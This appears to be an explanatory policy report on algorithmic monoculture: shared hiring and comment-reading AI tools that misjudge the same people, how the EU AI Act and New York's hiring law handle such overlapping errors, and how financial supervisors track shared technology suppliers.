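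The results look worse when positions are examined separately. Among positions with enough applicants who had stated their race, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed. Combining positions can hide such differences because opposite ones cancel out, as Zephyr's errors on hate speech did in the total. If one job's model recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, and another's does the reverse, the combined rate is 50% for both groups when applicant numbers are equal.

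New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a supplier give the auditor data from several employers, and that the official example seems to combine all of that data. An audit of pymetrics done that way could miss every failure found when positions are analyzed separately.

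Auditing each position would fix this but would not detect systemic rejection, which is visible only in the employers' combined records. The people who fail everywhere also may not share a race or sex. Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to obtain data from suppliers, who can link one person's results across employers. They also suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access. In this case pymetrics volunteered its data and could remove only confidential company information from the paper, but the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from doing the same.

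Even the audits that the law requires have been hard to enforce. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 potential breaches at 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, and that applicants often didn't know software had screened them. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

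### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Employers can also lose from sharing a hiring tool, even when it is better than what each of them had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this, and a small invented example shows how it can happen.

Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, A, B and C, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and ranks them B, C, A the other 30%. A shared algorithm makes the same mistake 15% of the time.

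If both firms use the algorithm and it is right, they hire A and B, for a total of 12. If it is wrong, they hire B and C, for a total of 2. The average is 10.5. If each firm uses its own recruiter, they miss A only when both recruiters make the mistake, which happens 9% of the time if their errors are independent. The average total is then 12 − 0.09 × 10, or 11.1. The firms do better on average with the less accurate recruiters because either recruiter can catch what the other misses.

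Neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter, however. The table shows what one firm can expect.

| This firm's method | If the other firm uses its own recruiter | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 5.55 | 5.18 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 5.25 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with 5.25 instead of 5.55. The loss would disappear if the algorithm's error rate fell below 9%.

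Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring the first person on its list, the committee can hire the second or meet again the next day to draw up a new ranking. Under the paper's conditions, it should meet again, because a new ranking may correct a mistake in the first.

The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three applicants, the shared algorithm lowered the total by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing doesn't always cause a loss. In one standard model of how people rank things, a ranking's accuracy matters but whether firms share it does not. In another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

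They left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit for a broad class of ranking methods. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) If every firm picks the method that suits it best, the total quality of hires is at least half of what the best combination of the available methods would achieve, for any number of firms and methods.

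The proof starts from the people whom the firms would hire under the best combination of methods. Other firms have already hired some of these people by the time their own firm's turn comes. If those already hired account for at least half of the best combination's total value, the actual total is at least half the best one. Otherwise, people worth more than half are still available. The firms could expect to get at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the methods they would use in the best combination. Since no firm wants to switch, they are already doing at least as well.

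This guarantee requires that, for any two places on the list, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better of two applicants first as the worse one. The example above breaks this condition, since its only mistake always puts A last. The guarantee is weaker for biased rankings. If the right order may be only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the firms are guaranteed about 39% of the best total, and if rankings can be arbitrarily bad, there is no useful guarantee. Even the guarantee of half only rules out a collapse in the quality of hiring, and an industry could lose a third of that quality and still satisfy the theorem.

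Firms can recover some of the loss by using the shared ranking strategically instead of simply following it. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) found in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* that this can greatly improve total quality.

With many employers, the advantage of separate assessments can become much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which an applicant gets a job if at least one firm scores them above a common cutoff. Good applicants are more likely to get at least one very high score, so as the number of firms grows, separate assessments select almost exactly the best people, however noisy each assessment is, provided that wildly wrong scores are rare enough. But applicants do better on average when firms share an assessment, because anyone who gets one offer gets them all and can take their favourite. Sending more applications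 helps less when the assessment is shared, which fits the result for 25 applications in the pymetrics simulation.

### When a repeated mistake becomes a wrong

None of this settles whether systemic rejection wrongs the people who suffer it. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that it does, but they accept that one employer's arbitrary policy generally doesn't wrong the applicants it turns away. Interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, for example, is silly and bad for the employer, but in their view employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. They make exceptions for discrimination, broken promises and areas such as criminal justice, where people have a right to an accurate decision.

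Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when many employers use the same silly rule. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data all happened to be terrible employees. The model might learn to reject anyone who went there. If a whole industry used that model, a Williams graduate would lose a career in it rather than a chance at one job. Creel and Hellman argue that closing off so many opportunities needs a justification, and that an accident in the data isn't one.

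A model can pass standard fairness tests by treating every protected group equally and still misjudge the same individuals each time. Breaking up a dominant supplier might not prevent this if its competitors train on the same data. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions, so that the same people aren't always rejected.

Their argument applies differently to different organizations. A British public body that runs a consultation has a duty to consider the responses conscientiously, so a single careless misreading may be enough to wrong someone. An online shop has no comparable duty to its customers, so the argument there depends on the misreading being repeated. The stakes are also usually lower than in hiring. The woman with arthritis loses a chance to get a form changed, which matters to her, but less than losing a career would.

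### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan, whose paper came out in April 2026, think the argument from exclusion fails even for hiring. (Raghavan also worked on the two-firm model.) Besides their point that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one, they argue that rejection by one firm doesn't guarantee rejection by the next, even if both use the same list, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining applicant at the second. And when firms use separate algorithms, a person who comes second on every list may still get no job if each list has a different person at the top.

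They would also put less weight on the pymetrics results, which record recommendations rather than hires. They argue that getting past the first screening is worth little to someone who doesn't get hired. If the models had recommended the people they rejected everywhere, and the number of jobs had stayed the same, others would have missed out on jobs.

The same people could still go without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so its ranking will change. They add that separate algorithms can leave the same person jobless twice in a row even if each reverses its ranking in between. Their reply is fair in general but fits pymetrics poorly, because an applicant who had played the games badly could do nothing to improve the results for 330 days.

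The pymetrics study supports the view that a single algorithm is easier to check than many, since the researchers could run 939 people through 495 models only because one company held all the models and data. But New York's experience suggests that a tool can be easy to audit and still not be audited properly.

Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument is that a shared ensemble can be at least as accurate as separate algorithms, but they doubt that anyone would build one for hiring. One firm may use a personality test and another may use applicants' social media, so a combined algorithm would have to collect both. Combining the judgement of many hiring managers would mean asking all of them, which would defeat the purpose of using software.

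They accept two objections to sharing when there is no such combination. One is that if the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the separate ones, employers as a group know less about the applicants than they would using separate algorithms.

The other, which they consider perhaps the most compelling, is that it leads to too little exploration. Suppose the first few recruiters who see someone's profile on a website scroll past it. The site rates the person as unpromising and stops showing the profile, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the rating. In one simulation, 1,000 people took turns choosing between two options, and each chose the one with the better record so far. When everybody saw the same record, an unlucky start could make people abandon the better option for good. When separate groups kept their own records, the better option got several chances,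 and the evidence favored it more often. Hedden and Raghavan proved that separate groups also have the advantage in general, given enough time. They note that large websites deliberately experiment with less promising options and that people's tastes vary, so real systems may explore more than the simulated one.

### Places in a report

The argument about a fixed number of jobs depends on each person taking only one of them. Once a firm hires the top applicant, the next firm has to choose someone else, even if both use the same ranking. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that other settings lack this constraint. Every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, and if they all used one ranking, fewer actors would win a prize.

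Listening is more like the film prizes, because there is no set limit on how many people an organization can understand. If every organization the woman with arthritis writes to misses her complaint about time limits, no other complainant necessarily gains.

A report, however, has room for only so many themes, like the ten topics in Copilot's summaries. Part of the argument about a fixed number of jobs therefore applies within a single report. If software gets better at noticing concerns about time limits, the report will sometimes leave out a different concern. But several reports can all include the same themes, whereas firms can't all fill their vacancies with the same applicants. The table assumes that five institutions receive comments on the same 40 themes and that each reports ten.

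| How the institutions choose | Themes that no institution reports |
|---|---|
| All five report the same ten | 30 |
| All report the same six, and each picks four others at random | About 18 |
| Each picks all ten at random | About 9 |

The middle row is closer than random themes to what good analysts might produce, since a few concerns probably belong in every report. Even in that row, a dozen more themes reach at least one institution than when all five share a list.

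The objection about exploration is also stronger here than in hiring. Firms that agree on who is best still have to try other people, but institutions that agree on the main concerns can all investigate only those. If none of them reports time limits as a concern, none will add a survey question about them or test a longer limit, and they will run next year's comments through the same software with no new evidence. Hedden and Raghavan themselves say their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms when everyone is free to choose the same option.

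Their doubts about a combined algorithm, however, apply less to comments, because the text already exists and having several models read it is much easier than asking every hiring manager for an opinion. But language models share many of their errors, so combining them may add less than combining independent assessors would.

Creel and Hellman's randomness might be easier to adopt in a report than in hiring, where a random choice can deny somebody a job. Each institution could keep nine places for the main themes and fill the tenth by drawing one of the other 31 at random. A given minor theme would then have about a 15% chance of appearing in at least one report with five institutions, and a 96% chance with 100. But the draw can include only themes that the software has found, so it would miss a complaint already merged into "technical problems".

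## The EU AI Act and harms spread across many low-risk uses

No law requires institutions to reserve space in their reports for rare complaints. The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of software than New York's hiring law, but it too applies to one system at a time. Its requirements depend mainly on the purpose the supplier intends for a system. Two products that use the same model can therefore be subject to very different requirements. If a hundred organizations each use a model in a harmless way, each has the same duties as if it were the only one.

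Common descriptions of the Act divide AI systems into four risk tiers. The high-risk tier has two starting dates.

| Tier | What it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A short list of practices, including inferring workers' emotions | A ban, with some exceptions | 2 February 2025 (two newer bans: 2 December 2026) |
| High risk: uses listed in Annex III | Screening job applicants, for example | Risk management, data checks, record-keeping, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
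| High risk: regulated products | Some medical devices, for example | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text | Telling people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Helping staff to understand AI | 2 February 2025 |

An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set the dates for the high-risk tier. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Without it, the duties for Annex III uses would have applied from August 2026. According to the law, the change was made because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Parliament backed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*,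 2026).

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act now lets organizations use sensitive data, such as whether someone has a disability, to look for bias in low-risk systems too, under strict conditions. An EU ministry could therefore check whether its consultation tool misreads disabled people, as Incubator for AI did for Consult, but the Act doesn't require it to.

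The other provision exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Suppliers often change the models in their products, so the number of systems that stay exempt could depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

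### Four pieces of software

To classify a system, a supplier checks whether the Act bans its purpose and then whether Annex III lists it. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work.

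| Software | Likely tier | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finds themes in consultation responses | Minimal risk, with a possible duty to label published text | Using it to assess individual claims for benefits or asylum |
| Summarizes anonymous staff comments | Minimal risk | Using it to evaluate particular managers |
| Scores named workers' messages | High risk | Inferring emotions from typing rhythm (prohibited) |
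| Sorts customers' calls by topic | Minimal risk | Inferring emotions from callers' voices (high risk) or employees' voices (prohibited) |

Annex III covers software meant to influence elections and referendums, but has no entry for software that helps officials read consultation responses, so the supplier of a theme-finding tool doesn't need the exemption. If a ministry publishes an AI-written summary to inform the public, it must disclose that AI wrote the text, unless someone has reviewed it and holds editorial responsibility. The disclosure needn't identify the model or what the summary leaves out. Annex III does cover software that helps authorities examine asylum applications. If both tools were used in the EU, the Home Office's tool for summarizing asylum interviews could therefore be high-risk while Consult was not, even though both reportedly use GPT-4o.

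The Annex III entries relevant to staff comments are those on employment, which cover recruitment, decisions about promotion and dismissal, and the monitoring and evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour. A summary of anonymous comments probably falls outside them because it describes a workplace and doesn't evaluate individuals. This is less clear when software splits the results by team, because a report on a team is partly a report on its manager, who is also an employee. An employer that began using the summaries in managers' appraisals could change the system's purpose enough to take on the supplier's legal duties.

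Survey software also labels comments as positive or negative. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission treats such sentiment analysis of written text as permitted, despite the Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban. Biometric data is data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face, and the Commission includes the way a person types. An employer would therefore break the ban if its software inferred reluctance or boredom from the slow typing of the woman with arthritis, but not if the software misunderstood what she wrote.

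An employer's software might read named workers' chat messages and score each person for cooperation, which Annex III lists as monitoring and evaluating behaviour. The supplier couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that the score only prepares a manager's assessment, because scoring a person's behaviour is profiling. Once the duties apply, the employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

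A call analyser could belong to any of three tiers, depending on its features. If it only transcribes a shop's calls and counts the topics, Annex III doesn't cover it. If it infers anger from callers' tone of voice, it is a high-risk emotion recognition system, and the shop must tell callers about it. Using it to infer the emotions of the staff who answer the phone from their voices is banned, except for medical or safety purposes. A version that uses only transcripts is still high-risk if it is meant to help managers evaluate individual staff. Any of these versions could mistake "can't" for "can" and record a complaint as satisfaction. The tier depends on what the supplier intends the system to do, so it doesn't indicate how often the system misreads people.

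### Adding the uses together

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation. When it does, it must consider how widely organizations use a system, how many people it could harm, whether it would disproportionately harm one group, and whether people can avoid or reverse the result. These criteria apply fairly well to shared misreadings.

The Commission can add comment-reading software to Annex III only if the use belongs to an area already listed there and poses at least as great a risk as the listed uses. Consultation tools might come under "democratic processes" and staff surveys under employment, but reviews of ordinary shops don't fit any listed area. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the Act needs new areas. The risk condition would also be hard to meet, because it would require showing that losing a comment is as serious as losing a benefit. And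 the Commission would judge one kind of use at a time, whereas the woman's three misreadings come from a consultation, a staff survey and a shop.

Impact assessments are even narrower. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Each organization describes its own procedures, the people affected and the specific risks to them. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on the supplier's. If the supplier overlooked a group, such as people with painful hands, every organization that relied on its assessment would miss that group too.

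Suppliers of high-risk systems must also manage foreseeable risks, but only those they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users information. A supplier can make its own product more accurate but can't control whether a rival's product misreads the same people. Its monitoring after sale must, where relevant, cover interaction with other AI systems, but two products that separately misfile the same complaint don't interact.

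Incident reports wouldn't reveal the pattern either. Suppliers of high-risk systems must report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They also have two days to report a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. But lawful errors aren't infringements, so if fifty organizations each lawfully misfiled a few comments, nobody would have to report it.

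Suppliers must enter each high-risk system's name, purpose, status and countries of use, among other things, in a public register, but the form has no field for the underlying model. A researcher could count the registered systems that screen job applicants, but not those that use a particular OpenAI model. Suppliers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption must also register, but suppliers of systems that Annex III doesn't list, such as consultation tools, need not. Regulators could work out which systems share a model from their technical documentation, which must describe any ready-made components from other companies, but only for high-risk systems.

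The Omnibus has made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest. If OpenAI sold its own survey tool, the AI Office would supervise it, while national authorities would still supervise Viva Glint, a Microsoft product that uses OpenAI's models. The two products could misinterpret what the same employees say, and no single supervisor would be responsible for both.

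### What the Act means by systemic risk

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" do apply to a model across all its uses. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level (including those that arise from the models' use), report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

Article 51 provides two ways for a model to enter this category. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on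 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵). *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) puts the number of models above the threshold at around 25.

Alternatively, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring how many organizations share a model, but the count includes all registered businesses with access, regardless of how they use the model or whether their errors coincide.

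Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Shared misreadings could meet most of this definition, since they spread through products and could affect fundamental rights if they fall mainly on disabled people. It is harder to show that they are "specific" to the models' high-impact capabilities.

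Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider what the AI Act means by requiring a systemic risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the risk had to be of a kind found only in those models, hardly any would qualify, because older models also discriminate and produce falsehoods. If it only had to arise from something they can do, such as write text, most risks would qualify. They conclude, with some regret, that the law as it stands requires a risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

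Misreadings don't fit this interpretation well, because sentiment services from 2020 already shared many errors and newer models may well make fewer. But the total harm also depends on how many organizations use a model. Suppose 100 organizations use an older model that misreads 10% of comments, and 1,000 use a newer one that misreads 5%. If each organization receives 10,000 comments, the older model misreads 100,000 in total and the newer one misreads 500,000.

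A regulator could argue that the newer model's capabilities made it popular and so created the larger risk. Hacker and colleagues argue similarly that discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because organizations use the most advanced models more widely. They are much less confident that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, qualify as a systemic risk, because these become rarer as models improve. The argument therefore seems more promising for misreadings that affect a protected group than for summaries that omit unusual opinions.

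Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. It specifies four systemic risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who follow the code should also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, and the code mentions discrimination. On that basis, a developer could add shared misreadings to its assessment, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that the less prominent risks will get much attention.

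### A wider definition

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader concept of systemic risk, based partly on financial regulation. They ask how large the harm is, whether its effect on society goes beyond the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections make it hard to predict or contain. They also distinguish four levels at which AI can create such risk. The examples in the table apply these levels to comments.

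| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organizations depend on one model | A ministry, an employer and a shop all use GPT-4o |
| Several models | Different models fail in the same way | Models from two developers both file time limits under "technical problems" |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads a model's errors | A misleading summary appears above a product's reviews |
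| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | A minister relies on a summary that omits an objection |

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk are best suited to risks from a single model, because each developer assesses its own models. The Act does not clearly require any developer to check whether its model and a competitor's misread the same comments.

Misread comments only partly meet the four criteria. There could be a great many of them, and if officials never learn that online forms exclude people, the effect goes beyond disappointing individual respondents. But an organization that keeps the original comments can reread them, at least until it has made its decision. Two organizations can also misread the same comment without either affecting the other, unlike in a financial crisis, where one bank's failure can bring down the next. The framework also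 sets no level at which a harm becomes systemic, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide how much overlap in errors is too much.

Hacker and colleagues think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four kinds of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's well-being, including gender-based violence. The assessment therefore starts from the harm, whether or not the technology is advanced, and the harm needn't affect the EU market.

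Under the AI Act, by contrast, a model could stop counting as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if people use it as before. GPT-4o is no longer among the best models, but Consult's official record still lists it. The Act's presumption based on training compute would keep some older models in the systemic-risk category, but the Act still defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced capabilities.

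The Digital Services Act applies to few of the tools that interpret comments, though. It could cover review summaries in Amazon's shop, which is a designated platform, but it doesn't cover consultation tools or staff surveys, however many people they affect.

### When every use is lawful

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, describes a gap between the rules for models and the rules for products. A product can count as minimal risk and still cause the harms that make its model a systemic risk. Carey's view that any system using such a model necessarily takes on its systemic risk seems too strong. A model might be able to help someone make a weapon, but a tool that only uses it to label consultation responses gives users little chance to ask for that help. The general point still holds for misreadings, which happen when people use products but may never appear in a developer's tests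 of the model.

Carey also argues that systemic risk works poorly as a legal category, because its boundary moves whenever the best models improve and developers help write the code of practice that spells out what it covers. Developers may favour risks they can measure. That need not exclude shared misreadings, since researchers have already measured how often models make the same mistakes on exam questions.

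Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* (2021) distinguishes individual harm from collective harm, which many members of a group suffer, and from societal harm, which damages an interest everybody shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. When three organizations misread the woman with arthritis, she suffers an individual harm. If they misread most people with painful hands, the harm is collective. If government then makes worse decisions because it doesn't know about the problem, the harm is societal and also affects people who have no trouble typing.

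Smuha points out that people may not know an AI system has harmed them, or may think their own loss too small to pursue. She therefore looks to environmental law for remedies that don't depend on individual complaints, such as public monitoring and compulsory impact assessments. People living by a river can benefit from pollution measurements even if none of them could prove which factory polluted it.

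Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) makes a related argument in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026). It examines how AI products influence their users' knowledge, thinking and behaviour, which is almost the reverse of how institutions interpret what people say, but the legal difficulty is similar. EU rules mostly address identifiable harm to individuals, while many design choices that are each lawful may have a large effect together. The board mainly recommends that regulators explicitly recognize cumulative risks. It doesn't propose new legislation, and it acknowledges that evidence on the consequences for trade is limited.

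### Why the tiers may still be sensible

Grading the risk of each use separately keeps duties in proportion to the possible harm. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review for £240. If every such tool had to meet the high-risk requirements, the paperwork could cost far more than the analysis, and some organizations might go back to reading only a sample of comments or none. Stricter rules might also leave more organizations sharing the same few products, the problem they were meant to reduce, because large suppliers could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Carey likewise warns that wider duties could overburden small companies.

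It would also be hard to decide who is responsible for the combined effect. If five organizations misread the same woman, each has made one mistake, and none of them caused the overlap. The model's developer may have contributed, but so may the suppliers' instructions, a shared list of topics or an ambiguous comment that most people would have misunderstood. It would be unfair to fine an organization for other organizations' choice of software. This is a good argument against penalties for overlap, but a weaker one against collecting the information needed to measure it.

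Other laws also apply. An employer may breach equality law if its survey method disadvantages disabled staff, even unintentionally, and a British court can overturn a public body's decision if the body failed to consider consultation responses properly. Under data protection law, people can ask an organization for the personal data it holds about them. The woman could ask all three organizations how they labelled her comments and discover the pattern herself, provided they could still link the comments to her. That might not be possible with an anonymous staff survey, and few people would think to ask. Equality and administrative law are also limited because a court normally considers one organization's conduct at a time.

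### American and British rules for government

The US government also judges AI by its use. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, an impact assessment and a way to appeal. Software that sorts public comments on a proposed rule would probably seldom meet this definition, because officials usually base the rule on much more than the software's output. An agency could therefore use the same model to read comments on every rule it proposes without any of these uses counting as high-impact.

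Britain has no comparable tiers for its algorithmic transparency records. Central government departments are supposed to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The records can name the underlying model, as Consult's does, so a complete and current set would show which departments share a model. But Consult's record is old, and the Home Office's asylum tools have none. The requirement doesn't cover private employers or shops.

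### What no single organization can report

Suppose a ministry and a shop receive the same 1,000 comments, and each correctly reports that its software misreads 10% of them. The number of comments that both systems misread could be anywhere from 0 to 100. More precise error rates wouldn't narrow this range, because the overlap depends on which comments each system misreads.

A regulator could measure the overlap by sending the same 1,000 test comments to many products and comparing the labels. If two products each misread 10% of the comments independently, they would both misread about ten of the same ones, so 30 or more shared errors would be too many to attribute to chance. The regulator could also include rare complaints, such as objections to time limits, and see whether any product reported them. The test wouldn't require anyone's personal data.

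It wouldn't show how many real people write to several organizations, or whether a concern has disappeared from all of their published reports. Finding out would require comparing the original comments that many organizations received with what each reported. The regulator would also need to know which model and version each product uses, and when suppliers change them, because a test result may not hold after an update. Organizations often don't know this even about their own software. But banks in the EU already have to give their supervisors registers of their technology suppliers.

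## How financial supervisors track shared suppliers

Financial supervisors collect these registers because the financial system can fail even if every bank manages its own risks well. Suppose 20 lenders each use a model to predict which borrowers will default, and each model has a 5% chance of badly underestimating the losses. If the models err independently, the chance that ten or more lenders badly underestimate their losses at once is roughly one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model, the chance is one in 20, although each lender would still report the same 5% risk.

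### Models that lead firms to act alike

In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for such risks. It set out its view of AI in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Lenders that rely on the same model components or data could all misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, which the committee compares to the collective mispricing that helped cause the 2008 crisis. A common weakness could also make some households and businesses lose access to services, which resembles systemic rejection in hiring. In markets, traders who use the same few models could buy the same assets, then sell at once when prices fall, pushing prices down further. The committee adds that this could happen even without a common supplier if firms converge on similar designs.

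These are warnings about what could happen. The high-frequency traders and hedge funds that the Bank describes tend to build their own models. AI could even reduce herding by helping investment managers offer more varied products.

The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, raises the same concern in its annual economic report. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) calls for supervisors to get a better view of how market participants use AI, so that they can detect correlated exposures and herding caused by models. The Bank of England has begun simulating herding after a parliamentary committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

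The Bank of England also surveys financial firms about AI every two years. Its *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named. By the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems and 53% of the most important ones (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

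### From a contract to a designation

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how supervisors use these registers. ESMA, which supervises securities markets, and its sister authorities for banking and insurance collect the registers and, with national supervisors, assess which suppliers are critical. They consider how important a supplier is to the whole financial system, whether it supports firms' critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier they judge critical can respond before they make a final decision.

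Combining the registers can reveal a dependency that no one could see from a single contract. If a software company processes all the claims of 2,000 small insurers and charges each a few thousand euros a year, none of them would consider it a major supplier, but a failure at the company would stop payments across the industry.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors may have some oversight of AI models anyway, because the big cloud companies sell access to them. The British government's Consult, for example, used GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. But the list names companies, so it doesn't show whether anyone examines the models.

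On 2 December 2026, officials at a conference in Paris indicated that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A lead overseer can demand information from designated suppliers, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties.

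Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Who oversees them | A lead overseer from one of the three | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), jointly |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
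| What overseers examine | How suppliers manage technology risk | The resilience of specific services |

The Treasury designated four cloud companies as critical third parties in July 2026 and five more suppliers in November. The second group includes BlackRock, whose Aladdin software many investment firms use. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the government expects the total to stay small. The Bank said in 2025 that suppliers of AI models might qualify one day, though it expected specialized suppliers to be hard to identify.

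Both regimes focus mainly on whether a service keeps running. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) justifies oversight by citing disruption that hits many firms at once. A model that misfiled every complaint about time limits but never went offline could easily pass such an examination. Efforts to find out whether firms' models make the same mistakes are separate and less advanced, and still rely on surveys and simulations. Financial supervisors therefore have a working method for finding out which firms depend on which suppliers, but do not yet have one for measuring shared misjudgement.

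### A register for software that reads comments

The arrangement in the table is adapted from the financial rules, and regulators and researchers have not proposed it for software that reads comments. The closest existing proposal concerns hiring. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026), Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies monitor monoculture as a distinct risk.

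| Part | Nearest financial practice | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Register | DORA's registers of contracts | Organization, product, purpose, model, version, date of last change |
| Share per model | The Bank's counts of suppliers | How many deployments, and how many comments, depend on each model |
| Common test | Exercises that put one scenario to many firms | One set of comments for every registered product |
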